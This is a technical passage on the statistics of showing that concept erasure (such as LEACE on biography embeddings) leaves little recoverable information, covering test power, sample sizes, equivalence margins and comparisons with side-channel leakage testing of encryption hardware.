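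In most applications, the practical approach is to specify which kinds of dependence matter. *Discussion of 'Multivariate Fisher's independence test for multivariate dependence'* (2022) notes that, with continuous data, no independence test can have power against every form of dependence, even at a fixed strength. Most tests in use are best at detecting patterns that vary slowly across the data. The paper treats this as a methodological choice, since someone with other interests could design a test for rapid variation. Zhang (2016), in *BET on Independence*, instead limits the resolution by looking for dependence in the first few binary digits of each variable. A claim of absence based on such a test applies only down to that level of detail.

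For concept erasure, the natural restriction is to a family of probes. Belrose and colleagues relate their theorem to a measure called V-information, where $V$ is the chosen family. In the notation used above,

$$I_V(X \to C) = H_V(C) - H_V(C \mid X).$$

Here $H_V(C)$ is the lowest expected cross-entropy that a constant guess can achieve, and $H_V(C \mid X)$ is the lowest that any predictor in $V$ can achieve using the representation. A representation is $\varepsilon$-guarded if the difference between the two is below $\varepsilon$. LEACE makes this difference exactly zero on the fitting data when $V$ contains only linear predictors. If $V$ contains every possible predictor, a difference of zero means that the representation and the concept are fully independent.

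The size of the family determines whether a sample can support the claim. A standard measure of size is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. It is 769 for linear classifiers on 768 numbers. *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) shows that the number of examples needed to learn reliably in the worst case grows at least in proportion to this dimension. If the dimension is infinite, as for the family of all classifiers, no performance guarantee holds for every distribution.

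A finite list of probes is easier to handle. Suppose a team trains $N$ probes and then scores them all on the same $n$ held-out biographies. The probability that any measured accuracy differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2N e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 probes and 10,000 biographies, there is at least a 95% probability that every measured accuracy is within 2.3 points of the true accuracy. If the best probe scores 51%, the team can say that none is truly above 53.3%. A million probes would increase the margin only to 3.0 points. The result is a claim of absence for every probe on the list, and it needs no assumption about how the vectors encode gender. It does not cover probes outside the list.

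That restriction can matter even when the concept follows a simple rule. Suppose a biography's gender label depends on whether an odd or even number of 30 particular coordinates lie above their medians. Small neural networks trained in the usual way would very probably do no better than chance, so a team could truthfully report that gender was absent for those probes. But each labelled biography gives one equation about which coordinates count, and someone who suspected such a rule could solve the equations from about 800 biographies to identify all 30.

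## How many examples a claim of absence needs

Once a team has chosen a probe, the number of test examples determines how little remaining concept information the team can detect and how low an upper limit it can set on what remains. The team can calculate both before collecting any data.

### The power of an accuracy test

Suppose the labels are balanced and the probe is already trained. Let $n$ be the number of held-out test examples, $\epsilon$ the leftover (the probe's true accuracy minus one half), $\alpha$ the false-positive rate and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Then $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top share $\alpha$ of a normal distribution, or 1.645 when $\alpha$ is 0.05. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive the power in three steps:

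1. Without a leftover, the measured accuracy averages $\tfrac12$ with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The test therefore rejects independence above $\tfrac12 + \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/(2\sqrt n)$.
2. With a leftover of $\epsilon$, the measured accuracy averages $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(\tfrac14-\epsilon^2)/n}$.
3. The power is the probability that an accuracy from step 2 exceeds the threshold from step 1:

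$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\epsilon^2}}\right).$$

With the team's 1,000 biographies, the threshold is 52.6%. The test's power is about 35% if the probe's true accuracy is 52%, 60% if it is 53%, and 94% if it is 55%. A null result is therefore good evidence that the probe's accuracy is not five points above chance, but poor evidence that it is not two points above.

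Solving for $n$ gives the number of test examples needed for a chosen power. A common target is 80%, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, also use as their minimum. For that target,

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645/2+0.84\sqrt{\tfrac14-\epsilon^2}}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1.55}{\epsilon^2},$$

where 0.84 is $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)$. Halving the leftover quadruples the number of examples.

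For an equivalence test, the relevant distance runs from the margin $m$ down to the true leftover $L$. If the team tests only the upper limit, it needs

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{\tfrac14-m^2}+0.84\sqrt{\tfrac14-L^2}}{m-L}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1.55}{(m-L)^2}.$$

If the true leftover is zero, this is almost the same number as for the ordinary test. If it is half the margin, the distance is half as long and the number is four times as large. These are the test examples needed for 80% power at the 5% level:

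| Leftover to detect, or margin | Ordinary test | Equivalence, upper limit only, no leftover | Equivalence, upper limit only, leftover half the margin | Equivalence, both limits, no leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 620 | 610 | 2,500 | 850 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 3,900 | 15,400 | 5,300 |
| 1 point | 15,500 | 15,500 | 61,800 | 21,400 |

The last column is higher because the score can miss either limit. Each kind of miss can then happen at most 10% of the time, so 1.28 replaces 0.84. When the true leftover is half the margin, the lower limit is so far away that testing it requires almost no extra examples.

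A test can also have too few examples for any score to pass. With a five-point margin on both sides, the 90% interval fits within the margin only if there are at least about 270 examples, so the team with 250 biographies could not have passed with any probe score. A half-point margin requires about 27,000 examples. With 1,000 biographies and a three-point margin, a perfect eraser would fail the upper test 40% of the time and the two-sided test 80% of the time.

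Recent erasers leave so little concept information that these sample sizes matter. Simai and colleagues ran three additional types of probe on their erased biographies, which predicted gender with accuracies 0.6, 1.9 and 3.1 percentage points above the majority rate. If those were the true margins, detecting them with 80% power would take about 43,000, 4,100 and 1,600 test biographies, respectively. All these figures assume independent examples, so several biographies of the same person provide less evidence than the same number of biographies of different people.

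### Rare concepts and AUROC

When one group is rare, the number of examples in that group limits the precision. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, give a power formula for any score $h$ that a probe assigns to an example. Let $c$ be the share of test examples with the attribute, $\tau$ the difference between the two groups' average scores, and $V_1$ and $V_0$ the variances of the score with and without the attribute. Then

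$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\tau}{\sigma}-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right), \qquad \sigma^2=\frac{(1-c)V_1+cV_0}{c(1-c)}.$$

Suppose $h$ is 1 when the probe answers "yes" and 0 when it answers "no". Then $\tau$ is twice the amount by which balanced accuracy exceeds 50%. The variances are at most $\tfrac14$, so detecting an excess of $L$ takes at most about

$$n \approx \frac{1.55}{4c(1-c)L^2}.$$

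For an excess of five points, this gives 620 examples if the groups are equal, 1,700 if 10% of people have the attribute, and 15,600 if 1% do. The number of people with the attribute changes much less, from 310 to 170 to 156. However many people without the attribute are added, the test still needs at least about 155 people with it, or about 3,900 for an excess of one point. A team studying a rare attribute should therefore plan around how many people with it are available. In the biographies, the larger group makes up 53.7%, so the imbalance adds less than 1% to the total.

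The AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{12c(1-c)n}$. With balanced groups, detecting an AUROC of $0.5+\delta$ with 80% power takes about $2.1/\delta^2$ examples. The constant is larger than in the $1.55/\epsilon^2$ for accuracy, but $\delta$ is usually larger than $\epsilon$ for the same probe. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with equal variance, a probe with 55% accuracy has an AUROC of 0.57. Detecting it takes about 415 examples by AUROC and 620 by accuracy.

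### One probe, one procedure or every probe

Everything so far concerns a probe with fixed weights. A few thousand test examples can support the modest claim that this probe is less than two points above chance. A team might instead want to claim that probes trained in this way, on this many examples, are less than two points above chance on average. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2017) formally distinguishes the accuracy of a single predictor from the accuracy of a learning algorithm, which is the average accuracy of the predictors it produces from different training samples. To support a claim about the algorithm, the team has to repeat the training on new samples. The most ambitious claim is that no probe in a family, such as all linear classifiers, exceeds the limit.

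These claims can have different answers for the same vectors. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, use a formula for the expected accuracy of a linear classifier trained on $k$ examples per group in $d$ dimensions:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Psi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2d/(k\Psi^2)}}\right).$$

Here $\Psi$ is the distance between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations after rescaling the vectors to vary equally in all directions. The best possible linear classifier has an accuracy of $\Phi(\Psi/2)$, and the square root shows how much accuracy the trained one loses by having to estimate the direction between the averages. Suppose the best linear probe on 768 dimensions would be 55% accurate:

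| Training examples per group | Expected accuracy | Test examples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.0% | 15,600 |
| 10,000 | 52.7% | 2,100 |
| 100,000 | 54.5% | 770 |
| Unlimited | 55.0% | 620 |

A team that trains a probe on 2,000 biographies and tests it on enough others could correctly report that the probe scores less than two points above chance. Probes trained the same way on other samples of that size would probably also average less than two points above chance. Yet some linear probe scores five points above chance, and anyone with 200,000 labelled biographies could train one that nearly matches it. The formula assumes normal distributions with a known, shared covariance. A real probe also has to estimate the covariance, which can make the probe much less accurate when examples are scarce.

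Retraining on shuffled labels tests whether a particular training procedure can learn a classifier that beats chance from a particular number of examples, so the result still depends on training size. Ramdas and colleagues prefer it to shuffling only the test labels because, in their view, it tests the broader question of whether any classifier that beats chance can be learned.

### Why "no linear probe" can take millions

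A claim about every linear probe requires a limit on sampling error that holds for all of them at once, known as a uniform-convergence bound. The simplest version applies the earlier bound for 1,000 probes to a much longer list. If $|F|$ is the number of probes in the family and $\delta$ the permitted probability of error, that bound limits the error in every measured accuracy to

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|F|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

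Suppose the concept is completely absent. Luck may still lift the best measured accuracy to $50\%+\eta$, and the team then has to allow for a true accuracy another $\eta$ higher. To be sure of supporting a margin $m$, it needs $2\eta \le m$, so

$$n = \frac{2\ln(2|F|/\delta)}{m^2}.$$

A linear probe on 768 dimensions has 769 adjustable numbers, counting the constant. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, there are $2^{32\times 769}$ possible probes, a number whose natural logarithm is about 17,000. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound requires about 14 million examples for a margin of five points, 85 million for two points and 340 million for one point. Each figure is roughly 22,000 times the number required for a single probe at the same margin.

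Zhu and colleagues apply the same bound to a logistic probe but count the family as $2^{32}\times 769$ when it should be $(2^{32})^{769}$. Their count would reduce the requirement for two points to about 240,000 examples, even with their much stricter $\delta$ of $10^{-8}$. The recommended sample sizes gave power above 0.8 in their own experiments, but those experiments compared pairs of probing set-ups, which is much easier than limiting every probe.

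The bound is pessimistic, since very many of the listed probes give the same answers on almost every biography. But overfitting alone keeps the number of examples required high. On random labels, a linear probe scores about $\Phi(\sqrt{d/n})$ on the examples used to fit it. That is roughly two-thirds correct with 3,900 biographies, and the score only falls to 52% with about 300,000. An argument based on the best score in the sample therefore requires at least 80 times as many examples as a test of one fixed probe.

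Strong assumptions can reduce the number of examples needed. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same known covariance, the accuracy of the best linear probe depends only on the distance between the averages. The team can estimate that distance without first finding the direction in which the averages differ. With 768 dimensions, about 42,000 biographies would give 80% power to show that no linear probe exceeds 52% accuracy, if the averages really are equal. The smaller sample no longer supports this claim if the assumptions are wrong. In one example from the previous section, two groups had equal averages, but a simple threshold still classified 75% of people correctly.

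### Dividing the data

Most teams have a fixed number of labelled examples, so using more for training leaves fewer for testing. *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning* (2019) explains that a classifier with too little training data is unlikely to find a signal, while too small a test set reduces the test's power. Kübler and colleagues call an equal split the default.

In the example with a best possible accuracy of 55%, that default works well. With 10,000 biographies in total, the formulas above give a power of about 70% for an even split, 52% if the team trains on 80% of the data and 35% if it trains on 90%. When the signal is weak, the trained probe's leftover grows roughly with the square root of the training size, and the test's precision grows with the square root of the test size. The product of the leftover and the precision is therefore largest when the training and test sets are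 the same size.

With more data or a stronger signal, the probe's accuracy levels off, and extra examples become more useful for testing than for training. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for tests that learn a measure of similarity from the training data. A bound on these tests' statistical power is highest when the training set grows roughly as the total number of examples raised to the three-quarters, so the share used for training shrinks as the total increases.

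These splits maximise the probability of detecting any remaining concept information. A team that wants to pass an equivalence test has an incentive to train the probe on too little data, because a poorly trained probe scores closer to chance. The team should therefore base the training size on how many labelled examples a likely user or attacker would have. It should also plot accuracy against training size, since a curve that is still rising shows that more data would reveal more concept information.

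The eraser needs data too. In rescaled coordinates, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* estimates that a linear eraser fitted to $n$ examples leaves a squared distance between the group averages of about

$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the share of people with the attribute. If the attribute is present in 10% of people, the squared distance is 2.8 times as large as for balanced groups. An attacker also has to learn the remaining direction from other data. By the formula for trained probes, an attacker with 1,000 biographies per group would reach about 58% after an eraser fitted to 5,000 balanced biographies, compared with the 65% given earlier for the best linear probe. After an eraser fitted to 250,000, the attacker would reach about 50.2%, compared with 52%.

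### How accuracy loses power

Accuracy records only which side of the threshold a score falls on. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* explains that this treats a highly confident answer like a very uncertain one, which increases the variance of the test. Comparing the groups' average scores keeps the information about confidence. If the scores are normal with equal spread, a probe with 55% accuracy needs about 390 test examples when average scores are compared and about 620 when accuracy is used.

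This change doesn't require a new kind of probe. Kübler and colleagues prove that minimising a suitably weighted squared error also maximises the power of the comparison between average scores. When the groups are balanced, the same holds for the probabilities from a classifier trained on cross-entropy. A team can therefore compare the average probability its probe predicts for women with the average for men.

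A larger loss comes from setting aside half the data for training. Ramdas and colleagues compare the accuracy of a linear classifier with the best possible test of whether two averages differ, which uses every example for testing. When the signal is weak, their formulas imply that the accuracy test needs $\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2.5, times as many examples. Rosenblatt and colleagues derive a factor of $2\pi$, or about 6.3, from the same work. They appear to have squared the ratio, which would be correct if the signal grew with the square root of the sample size, but in these formulas it grows in proportion to the sample size.

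Their experiments still show a substantial loss. They reanalysed brain scans of about 200 people who each heard 20 human voices and 20 other sounds, looking for regions that responded differently to the two. A test based on average activity found 1,232 regions. One based on classification accuracy found 441, including 399 that the first test had also found. Both tests used the same shuffling scheme and controlled false positives in the same way.

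Rosenblatt and colleagues give several reasons. With 40 trials, accuracy can change only in steps of 2.5 points, so small improvements often leave it unchanged. Holding out data uses it inefficiently, and penalties on large weights can be too strong for testing even when they help prediction. Their simulations also shifted one group's average, which is the kind of difference that tests on averages detect best. When they placed the difference along directions in which the data varied little, neither tests on averages nor tests on accuracy were clearly better.

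That last reason matters after linear erasure. After LEACE, a test on averages will mainly detect the eraser's estimation error. Detecting any other remaining information calls for a nonlinear probe or a kernel test. The usual kernel test measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is the bracketed part of the HSIC formula for a two-way concept.

English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, compared such tests on two standard problems. One has points in nine clusters whose shapes differ between the groups. The other has altered sets of images of handwritten digits, in five levels of difficulty. These are the shares of 1,000 repetitions in which each test detected the difference:

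| Test | Clusters, 270 examples per group | Digits, middle difficulty, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a random forest | 34% | 43% |
| MMD, one Gaussian kernel of default width | 7% | 8% |
| MMD, several kernels combined | 77% | 59% |
| English and colleagues' new test | 93% | 77% |

The combined kernels beat the classifier, but the default kernel detected a difference barely more often than the 5% expected when there is none. *MMD-B-Fair* (2022), which trains representations to hide a sensitive attribute from kernel tests, also warns that simple default kernels can need unreasonably many samples. A null result from a default kernel may therefore be less informative than one from an ordinary probe.

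Classifiers can also be more sensitive than kernel tests on some data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to distinguish research articles on learning theory from those on deep learning with 149 test examples. A test based on a neural network's accuracy detected the difference in every trial, while a kernel test detected it in 88%. No single statistic is best for every kind of leftover information. Accuracy is still the right measure when a team wants to limit what a particular probe can do, as Rosenblatt and colleagues accept, but a more sensitive test can help the team look for information that the probe missed.

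### A p-value of 0.099 from 59 people

For complicated procedures such as cross-validation, shuffled scores give a better idea of precision than the formulas do. For example, in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) trained linear probes on vectors from pretrained models of brain-wave recordings (EEG). In one analysis, Zare tried to distinguish 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 23 with frontotemporal dementia, using one vector of 38,912 numbers per person.

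The probe's AUROC was 0.670. Zare shuffled the diagnoses 100 times and retrained the probe after each shuffle. The retrained probes had a mean AUROC of 0.517, with a standard deviation of 0.106. Nine of them scored at least 0.670, so the p-value was $10/101$, or 0.099.

If the spread is similar when there is a real signal, an approximate upper 95% limit on the AUROC is

$$0.670+1.645\times 0.106 \approx 0.84.$$

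The non-significant result therefore does not rule out a difference between the two dementias that is nearly as easy to detect as the difference between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. The same model clearly distinguished those two groups, with an AUROC of 0.860 (p = 0.0099).

The study was more likely to miss a moderate signal than to detect it. A score needed to reach about 0.69 to be significant, so if the true average score was 0.67, the test would have detected it only about 42% of the time. The true average would have had to be about 0.78 for the test to have 80% power. If the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, it would take roughly 400 participants to show that the AUROC is below 0.60, even if the vectors contained no information about the diagnosis.

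Zare says only that the result does not establish dependence on the diagnosis at the 0.05 level. A second analysis suggests that it would have been a mistake to treat the result as evidence of absence. With a different model and a probe trained on short segments of the recordings, the same comparison gave an AUROC of 0.687. The shuffled scores averaged 0.498 with a standard deviation of 0.090, and the p-value was 0.0198.

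### Adding a signal of known size

A team can measure the power of its whole procedure by adding a weak signal and checking how often the procedure detects it. This is a positive control, like running a medical test on a sample known to contain the disease. Unedited vectors are a poor control because their signal is too strong, as in the tests on tweets.

Rosenblatt and colleagues provide a template in their simulations, where they add a fixed vector to every example in one group and vary its length, including a length of zero. Zhu and colleagues also tested their sample-size method on artificial noise and confirmed that larger datasets gave more power. For erased biographies, the control could work like this:

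1. Shuffle the gender labels, so that any real leftover cannot help the probe.
2. Rescale the erased vectors to vary equally in all directions, and choose a direction at random.
3. Move the vectors labelled "woman" a small distance one way along it and those labelled "man" the same distance the other way. If the values along that direction are roughly normal, a total separation of 0.25 standard deviations gives the best linear probe an accuracy of 55%, and 0.10 gives 52%.
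4. Undo the rescaling and run the full procedure with the planned numbers of training and test examples, including any tuning.
5. Repeat this with new shuffles and directions, and count how often the test detects the signal.

With 200 repetitions, the estimated power has a standard error of about three percentage points. The team should also run the control without the added signal. A test at the 5% level should then reject independence in at most about 5% of repetitions.

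The control's result can be very different from the calculation for a fixed probe, because the control measures both how hard it is to find the signal and how hard it is to confirm it. With 1,000 test biographies, a probe that is 55% accurate gives a power of 94%. But if the team trains its probe on only 2,000 biographies, the probe reaches about 51% accuracy on a signal that would allow 55%, and the power falls to about 16%.

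It measures them only for the kind of signal added. Penalties on large weights can hide a signal in directions where the original vectors vary little, so the team should try some of those directions as well as random ones. It should also add a signal that no linear probe can use. For example, it could take two independent coordinates that are symmetric around zero. In 10% of the biographies, it would flip the sign of the second coordinate where needed to make their product positive for women and negative for men. The group averages stay equal, but a probe that can multiply the two coordinates reaches 55% accuracy. If the team's neural network cannot find that signal, its failure to find gender is weak evidence that no gender information of the same kind remains.

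## How small a leftover may be ignored

The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin a team chooses. For example, a score of 515 correct answers out of 1,000 passed with a margin of five percentage points but failed with a margin of three.

Engineers who test encryption software also have to choose how small a leak to ignore. A program can leak a secret key if its running time depends on the key, even by a few billionths of a second. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) tested a program for Kyber, a method of agreeing on encryption keys, that had a known leak of about 20 processor clock cycles. The paper's test raises an alarm when the data show that a leak exceeds a limit set beforehand. It raised the alarm in 92% of 1,000 datasets with a limit of 5 cycles and 1,826 measurements, and in 11% with a limit of 40 cycles and almost as many measurements.

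As with the unlearning test that tolerated small differences, a failure to detect a leak is weak evidence that the leak is small. With the 5-cycle limit and only 441 measurements, the test missed the 20-cycle leak more than half the time.

The margin cannot come from the test data alone, because a team could then always pass by setting it just above the upper limit calculated from its data. On unedited biographies, where probes are more than 99% accurate, the margin would be about 50 points, and an eraser that did nothing would pass.

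*A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (Whitnall and Oswald, 2019) warns against a less obvious version of this mistake, calculating a test's power to detect the effect it has just observed. For 515 correct answers, the observed leftover is 1.5 points, and the power to detect a leftover of that size is about 24%. This power is calculated from the same score as the p-value of 0.18, so it adds no information. Whitnall and Oswald conclude that the effect size has to come from outside the test, ideally from the practical consequences of an effect that large. Researchers have based margins on the harm a leftover could do, on a reference such as a model that never learned the concept, and on measurement noise.

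### From 52% per record to 90% per person

For fairness, the margin follows directly from the largest acceptable gap in selection rates. Suppose a company uses erased vectors to choose whom to interview, and it selects 34% of men and 30% of women. Its selection rule is also a probe for gender that guesses "man" for everyone selected and "woman" for everyone else. This probe is right for 34% of men and 70% of women, so its balanced accuracy is 52%. In general, a gap of $g$ points between the selection rates corresponds to a balanced accuracy of $50+g/2$ percent. A company that tolerates a gap of four points can therefore use a margin of two points, provided the limit holds for every rule it might use, not only for one probe.

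Privacy can require a much smaller margin, because an attacker may hold many records of the same person. Suppose the attacker has the vectors of 1,000 messages by one author, a probe is right about each with probability 52%, and its errors are independent. The attacker takes the majority answer. The number of correct answers averages 520 with a standard deviation of 15.8, so the halfway mark of 500 lies 1.27 standard deviations below the average. The vote is right about 90% of the time. If the probe is right 51% of the time, the vote is right about 74% of the time. For $k$ records and a leftover of $\epsilon$,

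$$\text{accuracy of the vote} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\epsilon^2}}\right).$$

A team can use this formula in reverse. Suppose it decides that an attacker should be right about at most 60% of people. The fourth column gives the margin per record that this implies, and the last gives the number of independent test records needed for 80% power if the eraser left nothing:

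| Records per person | Vote at 52% per record | Vote at 51% per record | Margin for a 60% vote | Test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 51% | 10 points | 150 |
| 100 | 66% | 58% | 1.3 points | 9,700 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 0.4 points | 97,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 98% | 0.13 points | 970,000 |

Most people have one professional biography, but some have written thousands of tweets. A margin strict enough for an eraser on biographies could be far too loose for the same eraser on tweets.

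The vote gains less when a person's records are alike. Messages by one author share topics and habits of phrasing, so a probe that is wrong about one is more likely to be wrong about the next. If the probe's answers about people of the same gender have a correlation of $\rho$ between any two records of one person, then $k$ records are worth only about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 records are worth 91, and the vote at 52% per record falls from 90% to about 65%. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten, and the vote is right 55% of the time. If the records are near copies that always get the same answer, voting gains nothing. Dunsche and colleagues saw a related effect in simulated timing measurements, where positive correlation made a real leak harder to distinguish from noise.

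A leftover can still do harm when a person's records are similar. Suppose the vectors of 4% of people always reveal their gender, and each of the probe's answers about anyone else is a coin toss. The probe is right 52% of the time, and taking the majority of its 1,000 answers about each person does not raise that. But the attacker can identify the exposed people, because all 1,000 answers about each of them agree.

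A team with enough data can avoid the independence assumption by testing the vote itself on people left out of training. With a margin of ten points on the vote's accuracy, this takes about 150 people with 1,000 records each. That is more than the 97,000 records in the table, but the result already accounts for any similarity between a person's records. The team should also report how often the vote is right when it is nearly unanimous. In a large enough sample, this would reveal the exposed 4%.

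### A model that never learned the concept

A team can compare the erased vectors with vectors it already considers acceptable, instead of estimating harm. In machine unlearning, the usual reference is a model retrained without the unwanted data. A language model that never learned about gender would be much harder to produce, because gender affects so much of ordinary text.

A reference can also allow a large leftover, as Habbati and colleagues' retrained model did. If the reference for biographies were the text with names and pronouns deleted, an eraser could match it with a leftover of 18 points, based on the results of De-Arteaga and colleagues' neural network.

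The team also has to decide how close to the reference the result must be. *Testing Security Equivalence in the Random Probing Model* (Guinet, Graw and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two decisions separate for encryption circuits. In this model, each wire of a circuit reveals its value with a fixed probability, and $\epsilon$ is the resulting probability that an attacker learns secret data. The paper provides an equivalence test that compares $\epsilon$ for two circuits, such as a design and its optimised version, and another test of whether $\epsilon$ for a single circuit is below a fixed threshold. An optimised circuit could pass the equivalence test because it is as insecure as the original design, but fail the threshold test.

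A team can set the margin by training several reference models with different random seeds and measuring how much their scores differ. If the scores typically differ by two points, an eraser within two points of them is about as close as another training run would be. Habbati and colleagues based their five-point margin on variation between seeds. Unlike sampling error, this variation does not shrink as the team collects more test examples, so a small test set does not automatically loosen the margin.

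### A margin that widens as the data shrink

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* takes the margin for its comparison of LEACE with a modified version from the noise of the test, separately for two collections of images. The score is an AUROC, calculated among images with the same label for a permitted task and then averaged. To find the margin, the researchers shuffled the concept labels in the attacker's training data, retrained the attacker and recorded the AUROC. If $q_{0.975}$ is the 97.5th percentile of these scores, the margin is

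$$\delta = \max(0.02,\; q_{0.975}-0.5).$$

The margin was 0.0233 for CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces. It was 0.0785 for the other collection, 19,237 chest X-rays in which the concept is whether a chest tube is present. If the attacker's scores are roughly normal, these AUROC margins correspond to accuracies of about 51.6% and 55.6% on balanced data. A majority vote over 100 independent records would raise them to about 63% and 87%.

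The X-ray margin is 3.4 times the CelebA margin mainly because the X-ray data are scarcer, not because chest tubes are that much less sensitive than the CelebA attributes. Only 1,423 of the X-rays show a tube, and each test set has 34 with a tube but without a collapsed lung, the permitted diagnosis. With a quarter of the data, chance variation in AUROC doubles, and so does the margin. The X-ray margin is also uncertain because it came from only 20 shuffles, and the 97.5th percentile of 20 scores depends almost entirely on the highest two. If shuffled scores are roughly normal, another 20 shuffles would typically have moved the margin by about 0.02.

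Using such a margin to claim absence would undo the main advantage of an equivalence test, because a team would again benefit from collecting less data. Suppose the team sets the margin at 1.96 standard deviations above 0.5, without the minimum of 0.02, and passes the eraser if the upper 95% limit on the AUROC is below it. The upper limit lies 1.645 standard deviations above the estimate, so to pass, the estimate can exceed 0.5 by at most 0.315 standard deviations. A perfect eraser passes 62% of the time, however much data the team collects. An eraser with a true AUROC of 0.53 passes about 31% of the time with 250 examples, 9% with 1,000 and almost never with 4,000.

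*Erasing the Wrong Thing* anticipates part of this objection by calling its margin "a detection margin, not a tolerance for additional leakage". That describes the rule fairly, and the researchers fixed the rule before looking at the main experiment's outcomes. They also use the same margin to test another hypothesis, that information remains after LEACE. A wide margin makes that hypothesis harder to support, but makes it easier to support the claim that the modified eraser leaks no more than the original.

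The choice of margin made no difference to the main X-ray result. The modified eraser's AUROC was 0.004 lower than LEACE's (95% interval −0.021 to 0.014), which would have passed with the CelebA margin too. The choice did matter for two other image models, which the researchers treat as secondary. The modified eraser's AUROC was higher than LEACE's by 0.025 (0.003 to 0.046) for one and 0.023 (0.007 to 0.038) for the other. Both intervals lie above zero and below the X-ray margin of 0.0785, but they extend past the CelebA margin of 0.0233. A reader who used the X-ray margin as a tolerance would therefore dismiss statistically detectable increases.

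The confidence interval already accounts for the noise in the test. The margin should add a judgement about how large a leftover matters, which a noise-based margin leaves out. A noise-based margin is more useful for planning, because it shows that the X-ray data cannot support as strict a claim as the face data can.

### How hardware testers chose a limit

Testers of encryption hardware faced this problem earlier, because chips can reveal secret keys through their power consumption. The best-known check is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which the company Cryptography Research presented in 2011. Testers record the chip's power consumption many times while it encrypts a fixed input and many times while it encrypts random ones. A t-test then compares the two averages at each point in time. The chip fails if the difference is significant at the same point and in the same direction in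 two separate rounds of measurement. The standard test therefore counts a failure to find a leak as a pass.

An international standard, ISO/IEC (2016), adopted TVLA as its only required test for this kind of attack on symmetric encryption, where both sides share one key. Whitnall and Oswald found that it could mislead in both directions. It used a cut-off of 0.05 at every time point, so a chip with no leak had a more than even chance of failing once a recording had 600 points. It also fixed the number of measurements at 10,000 or 100,000, depending on the security level, without saying what size of leak they should detect. (ISO/IEC (2024) has since replaced that edition.)

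To find how small a difference can still matter, Whitnall and Oswald attacked three devices, using up to 10,000 recordings of each. They kept the time points where an attack recovered the correct part of the key both with all the data and with 99% of it. The smallest difference between averages at these points was 0.041 standard deviations, and they took 0.04 as a guide. If the measurements are roughly normal, a probe using one of them would be 50.8% accurate with a difference of this size, yet the attacks still succeeded. Detecting such a difference at a single time point takes about 32,500 measurements if the false positive and false negative rates are both 5%.

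Whitnall and Oswald then considered a more determined attacker. Other researchers had broken better-protected hardware with up to 500 million recordings, so they proposed adding "tiny" effects of 0.001 standard deviations to the sizes that matter in practice. Detecting one takes nearly 52 million measurements. With the standard's 100,000, the test would find it less than 4% of the time. As with voting, smaller leftovers become harmful as the attacker collects more data. Whitnall and Oswald also warn against treating the number of measurements in a leakage test as a measure of resistance, since an attack aimed at a known weakness may need far fewer.

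In 2018, Bache, Plump and Güneysu, in *Confident Leakage Assessment*, proposed replacing the t-test with confidence intervals that can also support a claim of absence. Bache (2021), in *Assessment and Prevention of Side-Channel Leakage*, describes the procedure in full. The tester chooses an allowable leak, then computes an interval for the absolute difference between the averages at every time point, with a correction for the number of points. If the highest upper limit falls below the allowable leak, the device passes. If the highest lower limit rises above it, the device fails. Until then, the tester keeps measuring. (The intervals should also allow for these repeated looks.)

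In Bache's example, a protected encryption circuit showed no significant leak after two million recordings. The intervals still gave an upper limit on the leak, and after three million recordings some of the lower limits were above zero. When Bache simulated a measuring system with twice the noise, the t-test on four million recordings no longer found the leak, which could have been mistaken for security. But the intervals became wider and their upper limits rose, so a tester with poor equipment would have needed more data to pass the device. A margin based on noise would also have risen, cancelling this effect.

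The intervals rightly put the burden of proof on the claim that the leak is small enough, but the tester still has to choose the allowable leak. Bache's limits are in millivolts, a unit that depends on the amplifier and is a poor measure of what an attacker could do. Bache therefore also divides the leak by the noise to get a ratio that does not depend on the scale.

### One clock cycle

Timing tests seem to have a better unit, the processor clock cycle. Kario (2025), in *Side-channel leakage verification using statistical approach*, gives a criterion for absence, based on work on encryption software at Red Hat. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference in running time must be narrower than one clock cycle, and a significance test must find no difference, with a p-value above 0.00001. If the interval is wider, the tester needs more data. Some of Kario's tests used two billion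 measurements for each type of input.

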